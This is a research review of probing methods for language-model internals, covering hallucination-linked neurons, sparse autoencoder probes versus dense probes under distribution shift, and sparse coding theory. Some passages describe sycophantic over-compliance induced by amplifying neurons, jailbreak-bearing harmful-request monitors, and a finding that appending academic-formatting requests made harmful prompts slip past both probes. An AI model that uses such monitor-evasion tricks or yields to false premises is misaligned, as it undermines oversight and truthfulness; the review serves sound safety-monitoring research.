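Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user expressed doubt, and go along with harmful requests. Smaller factors generally had the opposite effect. In some models, behavior didn't change steadily as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as encoding "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and regard hallucination as one result of it.

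The re-examinations measured wrong answers instead, and found little effect. Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, using 200 held-out questions per area. The rate of wrong answers within an area changed by 0.19 percentage points, well within chance variation, and amplifying the neurons had no clear effect either. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons can signal hallucination without controlling it.

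Cavus and colleagues found that setting the selected neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant effect. If the neurons caused hallucination, removing them should have raised accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the re-examination counted every neuron with a non-zero weight, which can include those that predict correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues altered only neurons with positive weights. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%, so any disturbance may do some harm.

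Suppressing random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so only one point of the 2.4-point drop is specific to the selected neurons. The significance test compared suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unaltered, rather than with suppressing random neurons. In MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

Chen and colleagues found larger effects on references. Suppressing the neurons for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing those for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy on every part of the reference. But suppressing the neurons for years and venues also made those parts less accurate. Each figure comes from only about 100 references, so a gain of six points means about six more correct titles or author lists.

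The evidence that these neurons affect compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause factual errors. A neuron could make a model more likely to accept a user's false premise without affecting how accurately it names a book's author.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies used different tests and different standards of success.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
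|---|---|---|---|
| New data | Other factual questions | Other tasks | Other factual questions |
| "Hallucination" in training | Always wrong, refusals excluded | Any wrong answer | Never correct, refusals included |
| Main score | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC |
| Compared with | Random neurons | Performance in the original area | Chance |

Even Vaddi and Vaddi's probes transferred on average if transfer only requires beating chance, since they averaged 0.563 (95% interval 0.545 to 0.581). Many of the probes in the other two studies fell short if transfer requires matching performance in the original subject area. The choice of standard therefore explains part of the disagreement, but not why one set of probes lost so much more of its advantage than the other.

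The change of task probably explains more. Gao et al. and Cavus et al. changed the subject of the questions but still tested recall of a short fact. Vaddi and Vaddi changed the subject, the task and the form of the answer at once. Misjudging the tone of a news item isn't a failure to recall a fact, so there is no reason to expect a probe that detects failed recall to work there. Vaddi and Vaddi's result is a good reason not to use a trivia-trained detector on such tasks, but it doesn't show that the detector would fail on factual questions about law or finance.

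The labels differ too. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as incorrect, so a question the model always declines to answer goes into the "hallucinated" group. Their probes may therefore respond partly to refusals, which Gao and colleagues excluded from training. Vaddi and Vaddi's contribution score also omits the division by the block's total output, which could make transfer worse if the size of that output varies between layers or questions.

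Differences between tasks can make other hallucination detectors look better than they are. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined RAGTruth, a dataset of question answering, summaries and texts written from structured data. For one Llama model, 86% of the texts written from data contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flagged every text written from data, and nothing else, had an AUROC of 0.712. A leading detector reached 0.733, so it may have done little more than recognise the task.

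When Dubanowska and colleagues trained an ordinary dense probe on RAGTruth and tested it on another set of questions, SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.514. Poor transfer can therefore affect dense probes as well as short lists of neurons, but it isn't inevitable. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports average AUROC drops of only 9% to 12% between datasets for three detectors that use a model's internal states, although Dubanowska and colleagues found one of the three to be close to chance outside its training data.

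Chen and colleagues come closer to separating subject from task in their work on references. They trained dense probes to detect errors in one part of a reference, such as the title, and tested them on computer science topics absent from training. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92 when a probe judged the part it was trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 when it judged a different part. A probe for false titles therefore worked on new computer science topics but was almost useless for false author names, even though the same model produced both in response to the same kind of request.

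## Do sparse autoencoder features transfer better than ordinary probes?

In most published comparisons, a dense probe on a model's raw activations does at least as well on shifted data as a probe on sparse autoencoder latents. Probes on latents have done better in a few experiments, mostly where they could use the whole prompt more effectively than the dense probe could.

### Why researchers expected latents to transfer

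A dense probe fits its weights to labelled training examples, so it can use any difference between the two classes in that data. If the toxic comments in the training set happen to be short, the probe may partly learn to detect short comments. An SAE learns its latents without those labels, from a much larger and more varied collection of text. If one latent represents toxicity in general, a probe that uses only that latent can't also give weight to length.

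Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in a 2025 report on their negative results with SAEs. They had expected a sparse probe on latents to pick up fewer minor spurious correlations than a dense one. This requires the dictionary to contain a latent for the general concept, and the search to choose it over latents for spurious features, which may include one for short comments.

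Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built their probes on latents as follows.

1. They ran the model on labelled texts and recorded the activations at the last token in one layer.
2. They passed these through the SAE, which gives one value for each latent, most of them zero.
3. They kept the *k* latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples.
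4. They fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those *k* latents.

When a probe uses a single latent, the fourth step sets only a scale and a cut-off. A latent's value is a weighted sum of the activations, passed through a function such as ReLU, so a dense probe could in principle find the same direction. The SAE narrows the choice from infinitely many directions to perhaps 131,000. Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesised that starting from interpretable latents would help in difficult settings, such as when labelled examples are scarce.

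### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam, front-page headlines and the names of basketball players. They built probes on 16 or 128 latents from Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 16,000 to a million entries. They compared these probes with five methods that use raw activations: logistic regression with a squared penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

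Someone with several methods to choose from would pick the one that scores best on validation data. The researchers therefore measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test AUROC of the method that validation picked. With balanced data and up to 1,024 training examples, validation picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC fell slightly. They then tried three harder settings:

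- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Imbalanced data, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the total.
- Noisy labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them. (For noisy labels, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were also wrong.) The way the researchers broke ties may have counted against SAEs. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers then chose the SAE probe, even though another method might have done better on the test. But SAE probes also lost on average when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline.

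The researchers tested distribution shift on eight tasks, with 300 shifted test examples each. Two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Three involved detecting whether a sentence contained a phrase such as "living room", and the researchers changed the language of the sentences. The last three involved facts about historical figures, such as whether someone was a politician, and the researchers altered the names or replaced the real people with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on raw activations usually did better than the SAE probe. The paper's description of this test doesn't give the number of latents in each SAE probe, so the probes may have used more than one.

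### A latent that works only in English

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The probes may have used spurious latents, or relevant latents that stopped working on the new inputs.

To test the first, they took the top eight latents for each of three tasks, then had one language model describe the latents and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for entailment, but pruning failed for the politicians task. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

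The "living room" task supports the second explanation. One latent, which the language model described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. The description was accurate for the English texts but omitted that the latent's activity depended on the language. The descriptions were also a poor guide to which latents would transfer, since a latent that supposedly stood for laboratory equipment did slightly better than the living room latent on the French sentences, at 0.65.

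### Is it fair to compare one latent with a dense probe?

Heindrich and colleagues point out that a dense probe has many more trained weights than a classifier that uses a single latent, so the probe should do better on data like its training data. If the latent does worse there, that is weak evidence about whether it represents a concept. But having few trained weights was supposed to help under distribution shift, so doing worse than the probe on shifted data does count against the original argument.

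A probe on a single latent can't show whether the whole dictionary contains the necessary information, because a concept may be spread over many latents. Testing this requires probing larger sets of latents or training a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations.

Heindrich and colleagues also tried larger sets of latents for detecting whether a question is answerable. They had chosen single latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, the set of passages and questions on which the dense probe had beaten the best latents. Combining latents raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on other kinds of question the combinations did no better than the best single latent, and some did worse. This comparison is demanding because a researcher can identify the best latent for the new questions only by testing on them.

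In the later of the two layers tested, several latents and the dense probe did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if a variable has no value. A few latents also did well on questions about celebrities, where the dense probe did badly, but these latents did badly on yes/no questions. Training on the yes/no questions instead made nearly all the results worse. The unanswerable examples in the yes/no set came from pairing a passage with a question from a similar example, so they covered only one way a question can be unanswerable.

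The search on SQuAD missed some good latents in the earlier layer, but these may detect famous names rather than answerability in general. The celebrity questions gave a name and asked for the person's age, so a latent for famous names could tell which ones the model could answer. Heindrich and colleagues also suspect that the dictionary has specialized latents for knowledge about celebrities. The best SQuAD latents pointed in quite different directions, while dense probes trained on different samples were very similar. Several latents can therefore do well on the same dataset while measuring different things.

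### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested larger sets of latents more thoroughly. Their task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those with a jailbreak, text added to get around a model's refusals. The shifted test data came from different datasets and used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

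The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new data from the same source, but they transferred less well than the dense probe. The researchers then trained the SAEs further on conversations, in case the original dictionaries lacked latents specific to chat, but this closed only about half of the gap.

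Next, they trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so that the number of latents was no longer a limit. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on data from the same source | Loss on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times larger on shifted data. The SAE had discarded information that the probe hardly needed on familiar requests but did need on new ones, so choosing better latents wouldn't have been enough to match the dense probe. Compression had a similar effect in the bracket experiments by Friedman and colleagues.

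The dense probe scored 0.999, which left SAE probes almost no room to do better, so the experiment could show that latents were worse but not that they were better. A harder task might have compared the methods more fairly.

Smith and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even with a perfect dictionary. The SAE may also represent spurious patterns as cleanly as relevant ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the relevant ones. Or the dictionary may be missing directions or have learned them badly, an explanation that *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) develops for new combinations of concepts. After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

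### When the true features are known

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the SAE or from the model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature had a direction in a 768-dimensional space, so the features were in superposition. Some features tended to occur together, and others could occur only when a more general feature was present, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

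They measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Logistic regression on the artificial activations had an average precision of 0.980 and an average recall of 0.968, for an F1 of 0.974. The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of about 0.88. Matryoshka SAEs require the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, which favors using them for common, general concepts. Allowing more latents to be active at once increased recall but reduced precision, so no setting came close to the F1 of the logistic regression probes.

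The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the dense probes learned from labels, whereas the researchers matched each latent to the most similar true feature and counted any value above zero as a detection. A cut-off fitted to labels might improve the latents' scores. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so they couldn't give each feature its own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than a language model has concepts. In a different synthetic setup, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features.

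SynthSAEBench shows that latents can be imperfect detectors even if every concept is a direction in activation space, though it doesn't test distribution shift. Stronger correlations between features lowered F1 slightly, which fits earlier evidence that SAEs merge concepts that often occur together. A merged latent would give false detections on new data in which only one of the concepts appears.

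Newer designs may reduce these problems, but the evidence of improvement is weak so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probe performance that was not statistically significant.

### Experiments in which latents did better

The most favourable result under distribution shift comes from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues. They trained the bioweapons detectors mentioned earlier on prompts written by a language model, then tested them on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The probe on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the probe on raw activations, a larger lead than on the untranslated prompts.

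Latents did better than raw activations when the language or encoding changed, but slightly worse when the prompts changed from synthetic ones to ones written by people. The researchers trained this SAE on data that was 90% biology, which probably gave it more detailed latents for the topic than a general SAE would have. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also report an advantage for latents. They added up each latent's values over all the tokens in a text, then recorded a 1 if the total was above 1 and a 0 otherwise. Probes on all of these binary values generally beat dense probes on the last token's activations. For detecting toxic comments in several languages, the latent probes had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the dense probes.

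But probes trained on English still had 15–20% lower F1 than probes trained on the test language. Probes on all latents had the highest peak scores, but their scores varied greatly between language pairs. Probes on only 10 to 50 latents had lower peaks but did better on average and varied less. Some of the advantage of latents therefore came from using all of them, which gives up the short explanation and didn't make transfer more reliable.

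In both experiments, the sparse autoencoder probes combined information from the whole text, which may explain much of their advantage. Gallifant and colleagues' dense probes used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues let both kinds of probe use every token by taking the highest value of each latent or activation across the prompt. Taking the highest value suits latents, where a high value means that a concept is present, but not raw activations, whose individual values often have no clear meaning.

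Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation with a dense probe that learns which tokens matter:

score = Σₜ *a*ₜ(*v* · *x*ₜ), with *a*ₜ proportional to exp(*q* · *x*ₜ).

Here *x*ₜ is the list of activations for token *t*. The weights *q* determine how much each token counts, and the weights *v* detect the concept. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the probe on latents won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the probe on latents could use the whole text, it won on 19.6%. This fell to 8.7% once the researchers added the new dense probe. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so a few datasets make a large difference, although the paper gives the sample size as 60. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same experiments, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared after the researchers found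 a stronger baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried turning latents into ones and zeros, which made their probes worse. They took each latent's highest value rather than its sum, so this wasn't an exact replication of Gallifant and colleagues' method. They also didn't have access to the bioweapons data, so they couldn't test whether Bricken and colleagues' result holds against the stronger dense probe.

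### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper by a researcher at a security company, tested transfer on a larger scale, using 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts. Fomin trained probes on 17 of the datasets, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. A dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached an overall AUROC of 0.912 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. A probe on SAE latents reached 0.838 on the held-out datasets.

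The dense probe used layer 31 and the SAE used layer 27, so the comparison isn't exact. The difference in layers probably doesn't explain the gap, because a dense probe on layer 27 was slightly more accurate on held-out datasets than one on layer 31 (82.3% against 81.8%). The probe on latents also wasn't sparse, because its squared penalty can leave some weight on every active latent, so the result doesn't show how a probe limited to a few latents would have done.

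Fomin also looked for latents that worked as shortcuts, meaning that their weight shrank sharply or changed sign when one dataset was left out of the training data. Depending on the model, 28–44% of the most important latents were shortcuts. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy using latents, and 89% using raw activations. Because 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, recognising one of them was enough to predict the label. Researchers had hoped latents would make such shortcuts harder to find, but they seem to have made this one easier to find.

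### When each kind of probe wins

Shortcuts are easier to notice in a list of latents than in thousands of dense weights, so latents can help researchers check data even when they make worse classifiers. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before training the probes they reported. This probably helped the dense probe too, since without the SAE it might have learned the same shortcuts and transferred less well.

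Bricken and colleagues found a latent for academic formatting instructions, which counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless in their probe on latents. This led them to a weakness that the dense probe shared: when they added requests for an abstract or journal references to 300 harmful prompts, both probes classified nearly all of them as harmless. Such weaknesses can sometimes be found without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for punctuation that separated human text from AI text, because the AI text more often ended with a full stop. They also found this problem by running a dense probe on millions of tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest.

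A single latent can also do better than a dense probe when the training labels contain systematic mistakes. In a well-known set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a dense probe trained on the original labels did. A single latent is less able than a dense probe to fit the annotators' mistakes. But over all the sentences, the two matched the vote about equally often, so the latent must have done worse where the vote agreed with the original labels.

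A dense probe is the better default for a monitor that has to keep working on new kinds of request, if there are enough labelled examples to train it. A probe on latents is worth trying when a single latent matches the concept closely and the SAE's training data covered inputs like the new ones. Researchers can easily check part of this without labels. For example, running the "living room" latent on a few French descriptions of houses would have shown that it was hardly ever active. A dense probe that works well still doesn't show what it is detecting, so an auditor could use latents to look for shortcuts in the training data and leave the classification to the dense probe.

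## Why do sparse features fail on new combinations of concepts?

In simulations, sparse features fail on new combinations mainly because the sparse autoencoder has learned the wrong directions for the concepts, though its encoder also makes errors. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found this by testing several methods on artificial activations built from known concepts, with some combinations held out of training. This may explain some of the poor transfer in real models. For instance, the latent for living rooms that worked in English but not in French may have failed because the combination of "living room" and "French" was unfamiliar. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation on a real language model.

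### Storing a concept and reading it

People often say that a network represents concepts "linearly", which can mean two different things. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate them. Linear representation means that the activations *y* are a sum of concept directions *a*ⱼ, each multiplied by the strength *z*ⱼ of its concept:

*y* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ.

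Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each concept's strength from *y*. If the probe for concept *i* has weights *b*ᵢ, its score is the sum of *z*ⱼ(*b*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ) over all concepts *j*. The probe works if *b*ᵢ · *a*ᵢ is close to 1 and the terms for the other concepts, which are the interference, add up to almost zero.

In two dimensions, a linear probe can read one of two concepts without interference from the other, even if their directions overlap. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), a probe with weights (1, −0.75) scores 1 for cat and 0 for happy. With more concepts than dimensions, some interference has to remain, so the first kind of linearity no longer guarantees the second.

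### A probe that fails on an unseen pair

We can illustrate the problem using the three arrows from the first section: dog at (0.87, 0.5), music at (−0.87, 0.5) and Tuesday at (0, −1). Suppose each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, no text contains more than two concepts, and the label is "yes" if dog's strength is above 0.5. The training texts combine dog with music or music with Tuesday, and the test texts combine dog with Tuesday.

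If we give each concept its own axis, the boundary between yes and no is a flat surface at dog = 0.5. On the two-dimensional sheet, the boundary bends at the point halfway along the dog arrow. Texts with dog at 0.5 and varying amounts of music lie on a line that runs from this point in the music direction, while those with varying amounts of Tuesday lie on a line that runs from it in the Tuesday direction.

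The training texts contain only the first of these lines, and a linear probe extends it straight through the bend. Its weights are (0.58, 1), so it scores dog as 1, music as 0 and Tuesday as −1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies every training text correctly. On the new pair, its score is the strength of dog minus the strength of Tuesday, so a text with dog at 0.9 and Tuesday at 0.6 scores 0.3 and the probe misses it. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe finds only a quarter of the dog texts it should, and its accuracy is 62.5%. More training texts with the same pairs wouldn't help.

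*Stop Probing, Start Coding* derives this accuracy from the angles between the arrows. An equivalent formula uses *c*, the amount by which one unit of the unfamiliar partner lowers the score:

accuracy = 1 − *c*/2 if *c* is at most ½, and ½ + 1/(8*c*) if it is larger.

The damage partly comes from the cut-off. In the example, where *c* is 1, the probe still ranks the new texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85.

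The missed text is at (0.78, −0.15) on the sheet. The only combination of at most two concepts, with no negative strengths, that gives this point is 0.9 of dog and 0.6 of Tuesday. A method that works out which concepts are present could therefore still classify the text correctly.

### How many dimensions does each method need?

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of measurements. Here the list holds the strengths of *m* concepts, of which at most *k* are active, and the measurements are the *d* activations. Recovery is possible if the concepts' directions are spread out enough that two different sparse lists never produce the same activations. Random directions satisfy this once *d* is around *k* log(*m*/*k*), but the recovery method has to be nonlinear. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need *d*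 to grow roughly as (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) to work for every combination.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* estimates that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, requires about 920 dimensions if the method is nonlinear and about 20,000 if it is linear. A typical language model with 4,096 dimensions therefore has enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

The *k*² comes from the worst case. Two random directions in *d* dimensions overlap by about 1/√*d*. If *k* active concepts all push a probe's score the same way, the interference is about *k*/√*d*, so *d* must grow as *k*² to keep it small. Usually some push up and others down, and the total is closer to √*k*/√*d*. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that if the directions are random, *d* only needs to grow as *k* log *m* for any one combination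 to work with high probability.

The figures of 920 and 20,000 are based on setting the unknown constants in these formulas to 1. Using constants from the proofs and simulations, and allowing the linear probes an error of 0.5 in each strength, gives different results.

| Method and guarantee | Constants set to 1 | Estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, every combination | 920 | about 1,840 |
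| Linear, every combination | 20,000 | up to 2.2 million |
| Linear, 99% chance for a given combination | 1,400 | up to 15,300 |

The linear figures in the last column are numbers of dimensions that would be enough, but the true requirements may be much lower. The 2.2 million is more than one dimension per concept, which would make superposition pointless. Garg and colleagues' lower bound for graded strengths doesn't formally cover this example, because it would require an error tolerance above 2.2 for strengths that never exceed 1, but their bound for yes-or-no concepts does. The formulas are better evidence of how fast the requirements grow than of whether a particular model meets them.

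Vompa's more favourable result may also not apply to the combinations that matter here, because training doesn't produce random directions. Elhage and colleagues' tiny networks could use overlapping directions for features because those features rarely occurred together, but a new combination can bring together the concepts whose directions interfere most.

### Solving the problem afresh for each input

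Each latent in a sparse autoencoder is close to a linear probe. The encoder adds a constant to the probe's output and applies a function such as ReLU, but Garg and colleagues proved that these additions don't avoid the *k*² growth.

The alternative is sparse coding, which solves a lasso problem for every input. If *D* is the dictionary of directions and *h* the list of strengths, it minimises

½‖*y* − *Dh*‖² + λ Σⱼ |*h*ⱼ|.

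The dictionary directions replace the features in an ordinary lasso, and the activations replace the labels. One way to solve this problem is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA).

1. Set every strength to zero.
2. Rebuild the activations from the current strengths and subtract the result from the real activations, which leaves the part not yet explained.
3. Multiply that part by each direction in the dictionary, and add a fraction η of the result to the corresponding strength.
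4. Apply soft-thresholding by ηλ. If strengths can't be negative, set any negative ones to zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the strengths stop changing.

For the text that the probe missed, with η = ⅔ and λ = 0.015, ISTA gives these strengths:

| Rounds | Dog | Music | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Limit | 0.87 | 0 | 0.57 |

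The first round computes what a one-pass encoder would if it used the dictionary's directions as weights. Its dog score is below 0.5 because the Tuesday arrow points partly away from the dog arrow, which lowers the score. From the second round on, the reconstruction includes Tuesday, so the method can remove Tuesday's effect on the dog score. The strengths converge to values slightly below the true 0.9 and 0.6 because the L1 penalty shrinks them.

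FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, starts each round from a point a little further in the direction of the last change. Its error in the lasso objective falls at least as fast as 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of rounds. Neither algorithm has learned weights, so for a given dictionary and λ, the answer doesn't depend on which concepts occurred together in training.

An autoencoder's encoder learns its weights once and reuses them on every input, which is called amortised inference. This takes much less compute than 100 or more rounds of FISTA, but it loses some accuracy, and that loss is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the usual type of encoder can't recover sparse codes accurately even in cases where compressed sensing can. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments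 Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find the best code for each input.

Making the encoder more flexible doesn't by itself help with new combinations. In a case with three concepts and two dimensions, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. The encoder then recovered the pairs it had seen in training almost perfectly, but it assigned every example of the unseen pair to those familiar pairs.

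### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

The main experiments used between 50 and 10,000 concepts, mixed along random directions into fewer dimensions. The task was to tell whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5. When that concept was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. Every concept appeared in training, so only the combinations were new in the test.

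The researchers used the mean correlation coefficient to score how closely each method's codes followed the true strengths of the concepts. This metric matches each code dimension to one concept and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. They also trained the same simple classifier on every method's codes.

With the true dictionary, FISTA had a recovery score of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones at every size, and the classifier was about 97% accurate on new ones. The problem is therefore solvable. To find out what goes wrong in an autoencoder, the researchers kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For comparison, they ran classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary.

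| Dictionary | How the codes are computed | Typical recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| Classical dictionary learning, up to moderate sizes | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Autoencoder | Its own encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |

Replacing the encoder made little difference. The autoencoders' directions had the right length but were poorly aligned with the true directions. At 5,000 concepts, their average cosine similarity was between about 0.2 and 0.35, where 1 is perfect alignment. Most of the latents the encoders activated were also wrong. When 10 concepts were active, a ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 latents, of which about 1% were correct. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents, activated about 10, of which 3% were correct.

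With 100 concepts, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the recovery scores of the ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples. Classical dictionary learning reached about 0.98 with 1,000. On new combinations of concepts, the classifier was about 88% accurate with the classical codes, compared with 68% for a linear probe on the raw activations. The autoencoders did worse than the probe.

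The published accounts of this work disagree about what causes the failure. The abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* in the 2026 UAI proceedings attributes it to the encoder. It describes the amortisation gap as larger than all other sources of error and reports that solving for each input helps substantially, even with an autoencoder's dictionary. The abstract of the updated manuscript attributes the failure to the dictionary and reports that solving for each input doesn't close the gap. The project's code page, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues), does the same. One appendix of the updated manuscript still describes consistent gains from replacing the encoder.

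The results suggest that the failure comes more from the dictionary than from the encoder. At 5,000 concepts and with the best choice of λ, replacing the encoder raised the recovery score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders, which closed only about a fifth of the gap to the score with the true dictionary.

The encoder probably matters more once the dictionary is good. At 100 concepts, the TopK autoencoder's directions were close to the true ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, and FISTA with that dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. The TopK encoder scored no more than about 0.45 in the experiment on training data, though the two scores may not be strictly comparable. Sun et al. (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose grouping related latents as a compromise between using a single fixed encoder and solving for each input separately.

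No one yet has a good replacement for the dictionary at a realistic size. At 10,000 concepts, classical dictionary learning's recovery score dropped to about 0.3, and it was less accurate than the linear probe. It did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, so it had failed to learn the dictionary itself. The linear probes had an average recovery score below 0.1 at that size, yet the probe for the first concept still had an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations. A probe may therefore work well for monitoring one concept even if it is useless for listing every concept present.

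### Results on real language models

The researchers also compared the methods on eight text classification datasets, using Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Model | Classical dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

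On Gemma, classical dictionary learning beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by up to 2.2 percentage points, and beat raw activations on six. Its average lead over raw activations was less than 0.2 points on both Gemma and Pythia, which is too small to matter in practice. The dictionaries had 2,048 entries for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma, and at that scale it is feasible to solve for each input's sparse code.

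None of these tests involved a distribution shift, because the training and test texts came from the same datasets. The researchers know of no public benchmark that holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. The results show that sparse coding works on real activations, but not that it handles new combinations better than a dense probe.

Vompa's experiments suggest that the best solver depends on the model. They measured how much prediction loss increased when reconstructed activations replaced the model's real ones, again without a shift. For CLIP, an image model, the increase was 0.056 with a one-pass encoder and 0.023 with eight rounds of refinement. For Qwen3-4B, a language model, eight rounds of the same refinement raised it from 0.100 to 0.125, while matching pursuit, which picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution, lowered it to 0.041. Vompa attributes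 this to a few extremely large strengths in the language model, which matching pursuit removes first. In theory matching pursuit is cruder because it never revises a strength after setting it. If two directions overlap, the strength it gives the first includes part of the second's contribution.

### If activations are not sparse sums

All of this assumes that activations are sums of concept directions and that few concepts are active at once. The simulations were built to satisfy both assumptions, but nobody knows how closely language models satisfy them.

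If too many concepts are active, even a perfect dictionary isn't enough to identify them. When a text contains dog, music and Tuesday all at full strength, their arrows cancel, so sparse coding returns no concepts. With a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions and a constant of 2, the formula allows about 250 active concepts. Popular autoencoders let through fewer latents than that, but their designers choose the number, so it isn't evidence of how many concepts the model uses.

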